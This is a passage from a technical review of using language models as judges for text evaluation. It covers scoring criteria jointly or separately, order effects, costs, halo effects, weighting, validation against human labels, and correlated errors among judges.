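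That loss was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points, and close to zero for naturalness and overall quality. Annotators had declared a tie on truthfulness in 72% of pairs. The judges' rationales were also twice as long in separate calls, at 65 tokens against 33. Writing at length about the truthfulness of two responses may lead a judge to find a difference that people didn't see or didn't think mattered. The yes/no checks used by Zhang and colleagues have no ties, so their judges couldn't make this mistake. This would help explain why separate calls with written reasons did well in one study and badly in the other.

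The number of criteria seems to matter less than one might expect. On the dialogues that Rao and Callison-Burch graded on about ten criteria each, joint calls changed accuracy by 0.0 points for Luna, −2.6 for Gemini and +3.0 for DeepSeek. With only 25 dialogues, none of these changes is significant. The data do rule out a 5-point loss for Luna and DeepSeek, but not for Gemini. The criteria were also fairly short. None of these studies tested ten instructions of 800 tokens each, which would be much harder.

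The reference labels can also favour one arrangement. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with other models, and if those models checked one criterion at a time, their verdicts would resemble those of a judge that does the same. Human labels may instead favour joint calls. The PRIMEAPE annotators graded all five criteria for a pair in one sitting, so their opinion on one criterion may have influenced their grade on the next. A judge scoring all the criteria in one call could be influenced in the same way, and so agree more closely with the annotators without applying the definitions any better.

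### What separate calls leave unsolved

Giving each criterion its own call doesn't ensure that the judge grades it accurately. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models as judges of responses to questions about images. In each call, the judge compared two responses on one named criterion, with instructions to consider nothing else. For each criterion, at least two of three human annotators had preferred the same response and none had preferred the other.

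On open-ended tasks, the best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 70% of individual criteria but got every criterion right for only 33% of response pairs. Per-criterion accuracy is enough to explain the lower figure. Each pair had 3.3 criteria on average, and a judge that was right 70% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get them all right for about 30% of pairs. On reasoning tasks, o4-mini got every criterion right for 53% of pairs.

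People sometimes preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. In 35% of the open-ended pairs with such conflicts, o4-mini missed every conflict, even though it had judged each criterion in a separate call. A response's apparent quality on one criterion may have influenced the verdicts on others. Separate calls can't prevent this, because the judge reads the same responses every time.

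These figures shouldn't serve as estimates for current judges, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and Xiong and colleagues removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. *Multi-Crit* also didn't test scoring all criteria in one call, so it can't show whether that works better than scoring them one at a time.

### The order of the criteria

A joint prompt has to list the criteria in some order, and the order affects the scores. Xu and colleagues tested this with six open-weight judges on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of stories that people had rated on six criteria. They kept the scale for each criterion fixed and rotated the list forwards and backwards, so that every criterion appeared equally often in every position. The order had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, where chance alone would produce about three.

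Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in their smaller judge. Scoring all the criteria in one call made it more lenient throughout the list, but much more so on criteria near the beginning and in the middle than on those near the end. The order of the criteria hardly mattered for their 20B judge.

A significant effect can be harmless. Suppose that moving coherence from first place to last lowers every summary's coherence score by 0.3. The summaries stay in the same order, so the Spearman correlation doesn't change. This shift matters only if the developer compares the scores with a fixed threshold or with scores from a prompt that uses another order. A shift that is larger for some summaries than for others can make the ranking less accurate.

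Averaging over several random orders reduces this second kind of error and stops the scores from depending on one arbitrary order. If the shifts for a given summary vary independently from one order to the next, averaging over four orders halves their typical size. Averaging doesn't remove a tendency present in every order, such as general leniency in joint calls, and it doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the score options instead of the criteria, agreement improved mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

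Averaging over random orders of the criteria also requires more calls. With four criteria, four orders take as many calls as grading each criterion separately, where order can't affect the scores. Using one fixed order for tuning, testing and everyday grading is a precaution that takes fewer calls. That order will still affect the scores, but the test against human labels will include its effect.

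### What the extra calls cost

Separate calls are expensive mainly because the judge has to read the text again for each criterion. Let T be the number of tokens that every call shares, which includes the text and the fixed parts of the prompt. Let I be the length of one criterion's instruction and K the number of criteria. The judge then reads

joint call: T + K·I

separate calls: K·(T + I).

Many providers offer *prompt caching*, which stores the beginning of a request and charges less when a later request begins in the same way. If reused tokens cost a fraction r of the normal price, separate calls cost as much as

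T + I + (K − 1)(r·T + I)

tokens at the normal price. The bills that Rao and Callison-Burch report for Luna imply that r is about a tenth. The table applies this to a text of 5,000 tokens with instructions of 50 tokens each.

| Input cost, in tokens at the normal price | 4 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Joint call | 5,200 | 5,500 |
| Separate calls without reuse | 20,200 | 50,500 |
| Separate calls with reuse | 6,700 | 10,000 |

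Four separate calls cost 3.9 times as much as the joint call without reuse, but only 1.3 times as much with reuse. When the text is short and the instructions are long, the difference is small even without reuse. For a text of 200 tokens and four instructions of 800 tokens each, separate calls use 4,000 tokens and the joint call uses 3,400.

The judge's output narrows the cost gap further, because the judge has to justify each verdict in either arrangement. Judging by Luna's bills, an output token costs about six times as much as an input token. If the judge writes 300 tokens per criterion, its output for four criteria costs as much as 7,200 input tokens in both arrangements. In the long-text example, separate calls then cost 2.2 times as much as the joint call, or 1.1 times as much with reuse.

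Actual bills followed the same pattern in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests as combined calls, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Luna's cost ratio was lowest, at about 1.35, on texts with two or three criteria each.

Caching could have saved more money in the separate calls. The provider served 80% of Luna's input tokens from its cache, but these were almost entirely the general instructions at the start of the prompt. The criterion came before the text in each request, and a cache can reuse only an identical beginning, so the provider charged for the text in full almost every time. Putting the text before the criterion would let the cache reuse it. Because this changes the prompt, the developer should check that agreement with people doesn't fall.

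A failed joint call also loses more scores than a failed separate call. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, DeepSeek failed to answer five of 1,021 joint requests, losing 24 scores, and nine of 5,003 separate requests, losing nine. Software can usually repeat a failed request, so this difference rarely determines which method to use.

### Deciding by test

The published results conflict too much to settle the choice for a new judge, but a developer with human labels can test it directly.

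1. Write a short definition of every criterion. Otherwise separate calls may do badly only because the judge doesn't know what a criterion covers.
2. Tune the prompts for each arrangement separately, with the same budget. Instructions tuned for separate calls may fail in a joint prompt, and a comparison that uses prompts chosen for joint calls favours joint calls.
3. Run both arrangements on the same held-out texts, with the model and settings planned for actual use. If the judge will give reasons in use, it should give them in the test.
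4. Compare the agreement on each criterion as well as the average. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole texts, since the scores on one text aren't independent.
5. Choose the cheaper arrangement unless the other one is better by a margin fixed in advance.

Testing the untuned prompts both in one call and in separate calls makes the result easier to interpret. If they perform equally well either way, but the tuned instructions do much worse in one call, the tuned instructions are interfering with one another. Shortening them may then help more than paying for extra calls.

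Detecting a small difference in accuracy between the two arrangements requires many labelled texts. Suppose that on 20% of texts, one arrangement matches the human label and the other doesn't. With 400 texts, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 4.4 points either way. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 850 texts. A developer who can't label that many can still detect a large loss like the one in the combination test, and a smaller difference may not be worth the cost of the extra calls.

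How much a difference matters also depends on how the developer combines the scores. In *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), judges rated answers to questions about research papers from 0 to 5 for correctness, completeness and conciseness. The main score combines correctness and completeness, and a stricter version multiplies the result by conciseness. Claude-4 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the main score (58.5 to 56.9) but much lower on the stricter version (24.2 to 32.0), because its answers were less concise. A switch from joint to separate calls that changed only the conciseness scores could therefore change which model ranks higher.

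A developer can score some criteria together and others separately. In Darshan and Divekar's results for the small judge, only consistency gained much from its own tuned prompt, with its correlation rising from 0.256 to 0.363. A developer could keep the original joint call for fluency, relevance and coherence, and replace its consistency score with one from a second call that uses the tuned prompt. Compared with four separate calls, this would halve the number of calls and raise the average correlation slightly, from 0.305 to 0.311. The 0.311 is somewhat optimistic because it comes from choosing the combination after seeing the test results, so the developer would need to confirm it on new labels.

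## How the score on one criterion affects the others and the overall score

A judge that catches a wrong date in a summary should lower its score for consistency but not for fluency, yet judges often lower both. The separate scores then carry less information than they seem to, and a total computed from them counts the same mistake more than once.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in human graders in 1920. He found that superiors' ratings of army officers on qualities such as physique, intelligence and leadership were more closely correlated than the qualities plausibly could be. He called the cause a *halo*, in which the rater's general impression of a person influences the rating of each quality. Chehbouni and colleagues treat the mixing of criteria as a problem of *discriminant validity*, because a measure of one quality may partly measure another.

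Even a perfect grader's scores on different criteria would correlate, because people who write grammatical sentences also tend to organise their essays well. Correlation alone therefore doesn't prove a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-grading audit from August 2026, the average correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. The average correlation for human scores on the same essays was 0.64, in the middle of that range.

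### Measuring halo in essay scores

Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, who carried out the audit, registered its hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, each from 0 to 200. Sunkavalli then separated halo from real quality in four steps:

1. A statistical model estimates the overall quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency.
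2. The model uses these estimates to predict every score.
3. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score leaves a *residual*, which the software standardises.
4. For each judge, the software correlates the residuals for every pair of competencies and averages the ten correlations. The result is the judge's *residual halo*.

Suppose the model predicts 120 for an essay on all five competencies, and a judge gives it 160 on each. On another essay, the same judge scores 40 points below the prediction on each. The judge's residuals (its scores minus the predictions) then correlate strongly across competencies, as they would if its opinion of the whole essay had shifted every score. If the residuals were high on some competencies and low on others, with no pattern, the correlation would be near zero.

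The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human graders of English essays averaged 0.148, but this doesn't show that the judges were worse, because the two groups had graded different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. In a follow-up, eleven judges scored the English essays on the same traits as the human graders, and Sunkavalli fitted one model to everyone's scores in each set.

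| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the follow-up, the humans mostly showed more halo than the judges. Sunkavalli considers the follow-up the better estimate and finds no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained people, but regards the question as unresolved. According to the audit, residual halo depends heavily on the instrument and the calibration, so values from different studies aren't comparable. The same human graders' residual halo was 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only human scores, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores.

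The make-up of the group probably explains much of that jump. With eleven judges and two people, the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. If people value something that the judges overlook, their scores depart from the prediction on every trait, and the method counts this as halo. A model with only two graders understates halo instead, because its estimate of quality absorbs much of the impression it should detect.

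Comparing a judge with itself avoids having to choose a human baseline. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Some of this drop may come from the randomness of independent calls, which weakens any correlation.

### Damaging one quality at a time

A more direct test is to damage one quality of a text, leave the rest alone and see which scores move. For a criterion c and a type of damage d, one computes

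Δ(c, d) = average score on c before the damage − average score on c after it.

The drop should be large if the damage concerns the criterion, and close to zero if it doesn't.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ran this test with 18 types of damage on 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the damaged versions, and 40 annotators judged a sample to establish which criteria each type should affect. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell for four of the types when it was given detailed definitions of the criteria and scored one criterion at a time.

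| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

One summary of a conversation about tablets said that other brands were better than Apple, and the damaged version called Apple the best brand. Its sentences were still grammatical, but contradictions like this lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points on average. They also lowered the coherence score almost 20 times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order did. A developer who used GPT-3.5's coherence scores to find badly organised summaries would mostly have found inaccurate ones.

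How much an error affected the scores on other criteria depended on the type of error. Plausible details that the source didn't support lowered the score for avoiding invented content by 2.17 points, but the grammar score by only 0.41. GPT-3.5 gave lower scores for contradictions and language errors under almost any criterion, but barely lowered them for poor organisation or missing content, even under the criteria that covered those flaws.

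GPT-4 detected the intended damage better than GPT-3.5, but its scores on unrelated criteria changed more. Telling the judge to consider only the named criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. Including the definitions of the other criteria had no reliable effect, which makes it less likely that separate calls would work better if each prompt named the criteria to ignore. The scores on different criteria still converged when Hu and colleagues left the criterion's description blank. They conclude that the oversensitivity probably comes from the model's default way of evaluating text rather than from unclear definitions.

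Current judges may separate criteria better than these models from 2023, but two newer tests suggest that they can still be insensitive to the criterion they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and chatbot responses the same but reversed the criterion. The verdict should also have reversed, but it did in only 16.8% of pairs with responses by Gemma and 32.2% with responses by LLaMA. The judges could have relied on a general impression of the response or had difficulty with negative wording. Some of the reversed criteria could also have been faulty, because a small model wrote them and the researchers only checked them manually.

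*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a single criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it sound more certain. The 31.9% may understate their sensitivity, because the verdicts came from applying a threshold to a graded score, and a drop in score that didn't cross the threshold didn't count.

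Neither of these tests measures spillover between criteria, but the second shows why an unchanged score is weak evidence that a judge scores each criterion separately. If a wrong date leaves the fluency score unchanged, the developer also needs to check that the consistency score fell, because a judge that missed the error would leave the fluency score unchanged too.

### Implicit weights in an overall verdict

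Many judge prompts ask for an overall verdict as well as scores on the criteria. If the prompt doesn't specify how to combine the scores, the judge determines how much each criterion counts.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied this on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They had four judges give a preference on five criteria and then overall. The correlations with the overall score, averaged over the judges, were:

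| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A criterion's correlation with the overall score depends on how much its scores vary as well as on the weight the judge gives it, so these figures don't establish the study's conclusion that judges give some criteria much more weight than others. If a judge gives safety and style equal weight but every model is equally safe, the overall score will correlate perfectly with style and not at all with safety. Something like this happened here, since most models had nearly identical safety scores. A halo effect could also reverse the direction of influence, if the judge forms an overall preference first and then gives the answer it prefers a high score for style.

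The researchers' second experiment is more convincing because they altered the answers. They changed the best-performing model's responses in different ways and measured how much its overall score fell each time. Changing one important fact in every response lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Compressing them lowered it by 63%, even though conciseness was one of the criteria. The changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and a wrong fact may affect only one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have missed some of the errors rather than judged them unimportant. Either way, a developer who relied on its overall verdict would have had little protection against false answers in a pleasant tone.

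### Verdicts that don't follow from the criterion scores

A later study asked whether any set of weights can reproduce a judge's overall verdicts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, fitted the equation

overall = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₅s₅ + error,

where s₁ to s₅ are the judge's own scores on the five criteria. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. They call the share of the variation that the better equation explains *schematic adherence*. The rest was large for every judge.

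| Judge | Variation in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 90% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the unexplained part as implicit bias from outside the rubric. This claim is too strong because the prompt told the judge to choose suitable weights for each task. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half of the questions and entirely on style for the other half, and the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally. The best equation with fixed weights would explain only 50% of the variation in its verdicts, even though the judge had followed its instructions.

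Changing weights can't explain the whole gap, though. They matter less when the criterion scores move together, and most pairs of criteria in the study had correlations above 0.93. If individual verdicts were correlated that strongly, the judge in the example would leave only 3.5% unexplained, so a large part of the gap probably comes from noise or something outside the rubric.

When the researchers converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the ranking method hides the inconsistency of individual verdicts. Averaging many verdicts per model would also remove random noise. The near-perfect fit isn't very informative, because the ranking covers only about a dozen models and the more complicated equation has 21 coefficients, enough to fit that many points exactly, whatever the scores are.

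### Computing the total from stated weights

The alternative is to ask the judge only for the criterion scores and let software compute their weighted average. Here the weights apply to a text's scores, not to the judge's agreement with people. A stated formula always gives the same overall score for the same criterion scores, and users can see and dispute the weights. However, it leaves out any quality missing from the rubric, which a judge could consider in an overall verdict.

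Reasonable weights can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a judge scores two answers to a medical question from 1 to 5.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Total for a clinical reference (70%, 15%, 15%) | Total for a patient leaflet (40%, 30%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.40 | 3.80 |
| Answer B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.15 | 4.30 |

Answer A wins under the first set of weights and B under the second. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever correctness counts for more than 60%. If a developer publishes only the totals, readers can't tell that the choice of weights decided the result.

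Halo can change the ranking even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the flaw that already lowered B's correctness score by a point also leads the judge to take a point each off completeness and clarity. B's scores become 4, 4 and 3, its total for the leaflet falls to 3.70, and A wins. The flaw should have lowered B's total by 0.4 points, the weight of correctness, but it lowered it by a full point. The weights therefore have their intended effect only if a flaw on one criterion doesn't change the judge's scores on the others.

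A weighted average also lets strengths make up for a serious fault. A reply that scores 1 for safety and 5 on three other criteria still averages 4. As in tuning, taking the product or minimum of the scores guards against this. The minimum suits faults that make a text unusable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors near the threshold.

Someone still has to choose the weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, published a method in October 2026 that derives them from comparisons by a language model:

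1. For each user request, the model sees two criteria at a time and picks the more important one. It compares every pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree.
2. The software enters the results in a table. If criterion i is more important than j, the entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed ratio α, and aⱼᵢ is 1/α. If neither is more important, both entries are 1.
3. It looks for weights whose ratios match the table, which it obtains from the table's principal eigenvector (the solution of Aw = λw with the largest λ).
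4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example by ranking i above j, j above k and k above i, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons in view.

Suppose a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks for the correct city, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer that has the heading and closing scores 2/3, and a correct answer with neither scores 1/3. If correctness is more important than each of the others and α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the correct answer scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. If α is 2, both score 0.5.

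On six benchmarks, the method picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. It beat the best competing method on each benchmark by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and Yang and colleagues chose α and the tolerance for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may have favoured it. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once raised accuracy by less than a point on four benchmarks and lowered it on two. The study didn't compare the computed total with a direct overall verdict, so it doesn't show which is more accurate.

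The method weights overlapping criteria separately, so if three criteria describe the same property and the model rates all criteria as equally important, that property gets three times the weight of a property described by one criterion. The method also needs many comparisons. With ten criteria, it makes 90 per round for each request. A developer whose rubric stays the same for every text could compute the weights once, or have the people responsible for the product set them.

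### What halo means for tuning

Tuning can raise a judge's agreement with people on a criterion without making the judge any better at detecting what is specific to that criterion. Suppose that half of the variance in people's scores on each criterion comes from the general quality of the text, and half from something specific to the criterion. Half of the variance in the judge's scores also comes from general quality, but the other half is random error. The judge's correlation with the human scores is then 0.50 on every criterion. If a new prompt removes the random error, the correlation rises to √0.5, or 0.71, on every criterion, although the judge's scores still reflect only general quality.

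Hu and colleagues found signs of a halo effect in GPT-3.5's scores on SummEval. Its scores for one criterion sometimes correlated more strongly with the human scores for a different one, and its scores on the four criteria were mostly more correlated with one another than the human scores were. Human labels can also contain a halo effect, and an optimiser that rewards agreement with them will then reward a judge for reproducing it.

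A developer can look for the source of a gain by also comparing the tuned judge's scores with human scores on the other criteria. In Darshan and Divekar's experiment, tuning raised the correlation for consistency by 0.107. If the new consistency scores also moved closer to human scores for relevance and coherence, the prompt may just have made the judge better at recognising good summaries. If they didn't, the judge probably got better at judging consistency itself.

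A better sense of general quality helps when the judge only has to pick the best of ten drafts, but it isn't enough when the scores are supposed to show a writer what to fix. For that purpose, the developer could add deliberately damaged texts to the optimiser's selection set. A summary with a wrong date inserted would keep its human score for fluency and get a lower one for consistency, so a prompt that made the judge lower both scores would agree less with the human scores. Most of the labels would carry over from the original texts, but people would still have to check that each edit damaged only the intended quality.

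## Checking a judge against human labels, criterion by criterion

After tuning, a developer still has to test whether the judge is good enough on each criterion. This takes held-out human labels and an estimate of how well people agree with one another, because a correlation of 0.5 with those labels may be poor on one criterion and close to the best possible on another.

### The steps of a validation

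1. Write a definition of the criterion that covers the borderline cases, such as whether a wrong date counts as a major inconsistency.
2. Draw a random sample of the texts that the judge will grade in use.
3. Have at least three people label each text independently, without seeing one another's labels or the judge's.
4. Measure how well these people agree. If agreement is low, revise the definition and label again.
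5. Fix the prompt, the model and its settings, then run the judge on the held-out texts.
6. Compare its answers with the human labels one criterion at a time. Report the agreement next to the agreement among people, and next to the score of a rule that ignores the text.

For more than two graders, researchers often use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which also copes with missing labels and ordered scales:

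α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement one would expect by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

The sample must contain enough examples of the rarest label that matters. On 200 texts, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 points either way. But if only 10 of those texts contain a factual error and the judge catches 7, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The developer can narrow this interval by collecting more texts with factual errors, but should report the results on them separately because adding them changes the mix of labels.

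### Accuracy and the commonest label

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of replies for safety and call 950 of them ties. A judge that always answers "tie" is right 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. Another judge correctly identifies 40 of the 50 differences and wrongly reports a difference in 60 of the tied pairs. Its accuracy is lower, at 93%, but its kappa is about 0.51. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose the first judge, even though it identifies none of the differences.

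PRIMEAPE, the multilingual benchmark of paired chatbot responses, closely resembles this example. Its annotators declared a tie on safety in 94.6% of pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with a baseline that always gives the most common human label for the language and criterion. The baseline reached an average accuracy of 66.0%, and only one judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, did better, at 68.8%. On safety in Yoruba, three judges were right only 6% of the time because they almost always preferred one of the responses.

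The judges look better under macro-F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. Nine of the twelve beat the baseline on average, but only four did on safety.

| Criterion | Ties among human labels | Best judge, macro-F1 | Baseline, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 39.4 |
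| Overall quality | 13.8% | 51.0 | 22.9 |

Annotators declared a tie on naturalness in 95.1% of French pairs but 2.5% of Hindi pairs, although both sets came from translations of the same 20 instructions. The responses differed, but a gap this large probably also reflects how the annotators used the tie option. Only one person labelled each pair, so Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure agreement among annotators.

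Agreement rates can also mislead on scales with several levels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that constant scores matched the human labels on HelpSteer2 60.0% of the time, while their three LLM judges matched them 39% to 55% of the time when scoring one criterion at a time.

### Which criteria judges apply consistently

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer six yes/no questions about chatbot responses. One set contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as hiring. Another contained 56 requests concerning violence, crime and similar harms. The table shows how well the six judges agreed with one another in English.

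| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

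Raw agreement on helpfulness is almost identical in the two sets, but alpha is 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. In the set with the lower alpha, nearly all the advice counted as helpful, so the judges could agree 90% of the time without being able to tell which advice was unhelpful.

The judges agreed most on whether a response to a violent or criminal request was a refusal, which is usually obvious from the wording, and least on whether advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe because a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while other judges accepted the advice. They differed over what "safe" means, so a more precise definition might remove much of the disagreement. "Cultural sensitivity" is also ambiguous, since a judge can take it to mean mentioning local details or avoiding stereotypes.

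Individual judges also gave inconsistent verdicts on the same content. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated one English response safe but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English version had none either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this judge was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out.

A low alpha doesn't always mean a judge is unreliable. Across six languages, Command-A gave the same answer about refusal for 99.9% of the advice, but its alpha was 0.00. The advice contained almost no refusals, so the data can't show whether Command-A would recognise one. The study had no human labels, so it tested the judges' reliability but not their validity.

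### Small changes to the prompt

A judge's scores vary partly because the texts differ in quality and partly because the judge is unstable. *Item response theory*, which examiners use to separate pupils' ability from the difficulty of the questions, offers a way to separate the two. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges. Each judge scored the same texts with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A statistical model then assumed that

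P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))),

where θ is the text's hidden quality, which stays the same for all four versions. The threshold b_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and a is how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones. If a is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 1, a text of quality 1 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4, and a text of quality 2 has an 88% chance.

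Choi and colleagues derived two tests from the model. *Prompt consistency* measures how much the four versions differ in the spread of quality among texts that receive the same score. This variation should be below 10%. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and should exceed 0.7.

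On SummEval, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed both tests. GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency but failed on coherence. GPT-4o-mini passed on coherence and relevance but failed on the other two. No judge passed on every criterion, so a judge has to be tested on each one separately.

Different changes improve the two measures. On a dataset of conversations, more detailed instructions and a request to reason first generally made the scores less sensitive to the wording. For GPT-4o's scores on naturalness, the variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions and to 0.01 with reasoning added. But for Llama-4-Scout's scores on coherence, it fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with detailed instructions, then rose to 0.53 with reasoning added. Each figure compares only four versions, so some of these differences are probably noise. Changing the scale from three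 points to five raised marginal reliability for naturalness from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, but seven points brought no consistent further gain. Each score on a finer scale carries more information, so this improvement doesn't imply closer agreement with people.

The judges that scored images had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, among the highest in the study, yet their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. A developer can use a reliability test to discard unstable judges before paying for labels, but still needs to check the remaining judges against people.

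### Judges agree with one another more than with people

In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with one another and 0.28 with people. When one of the five was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same answer and the annotator disagreed. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In 57% of these unanimous errors, the judges preferred one response when the annotator saw a tie.

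Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. They included the three LLM judges and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. They expected Jev to make different mistakes because it works differently. The table shows weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, for their seven sets of texts graded on ordered scales. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

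| Texts | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | Rater with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
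| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed more with one another than with the labels every time. This alone doesn't prove that they share errors, because perfect judges would also agree more with one another than with noisy human labels. Noise must be part of the explanation, because in four of the six sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than a rater did with the other raters. That comparison slightly favours the judges, since a rater is compared with an average of fewer people. Shared severity could also produce the pattern, as all four judges gave lower scores on average than people did on six of the seven sets.

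Rao and Callison-Burch also analysed severity by taking Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in all, and checking whether the LLM judges repeated them. The judges did so in 96.0% of cases. The researchers estimated that independent errors would give a rate of 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. The result was similar for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, whose errors the judges repeated in 86.5% of cases, against an expected 47.9%.

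Label noise is harder to exclude. Jev made 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, and 62 of them were on texts where the raters disagreed. In some of those cases, the judges may have been right and the label wrong. The raters all agreed on the other ten, so those are more likely to be real errors.

### Why a jury of models helps less than expected

If five judges are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is still right only 70% of the time, so the four extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

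The *effective number of votes* expresses how much a correlation between errors costs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, and n_eff is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. However many judges join, it can't exceed 1/r.

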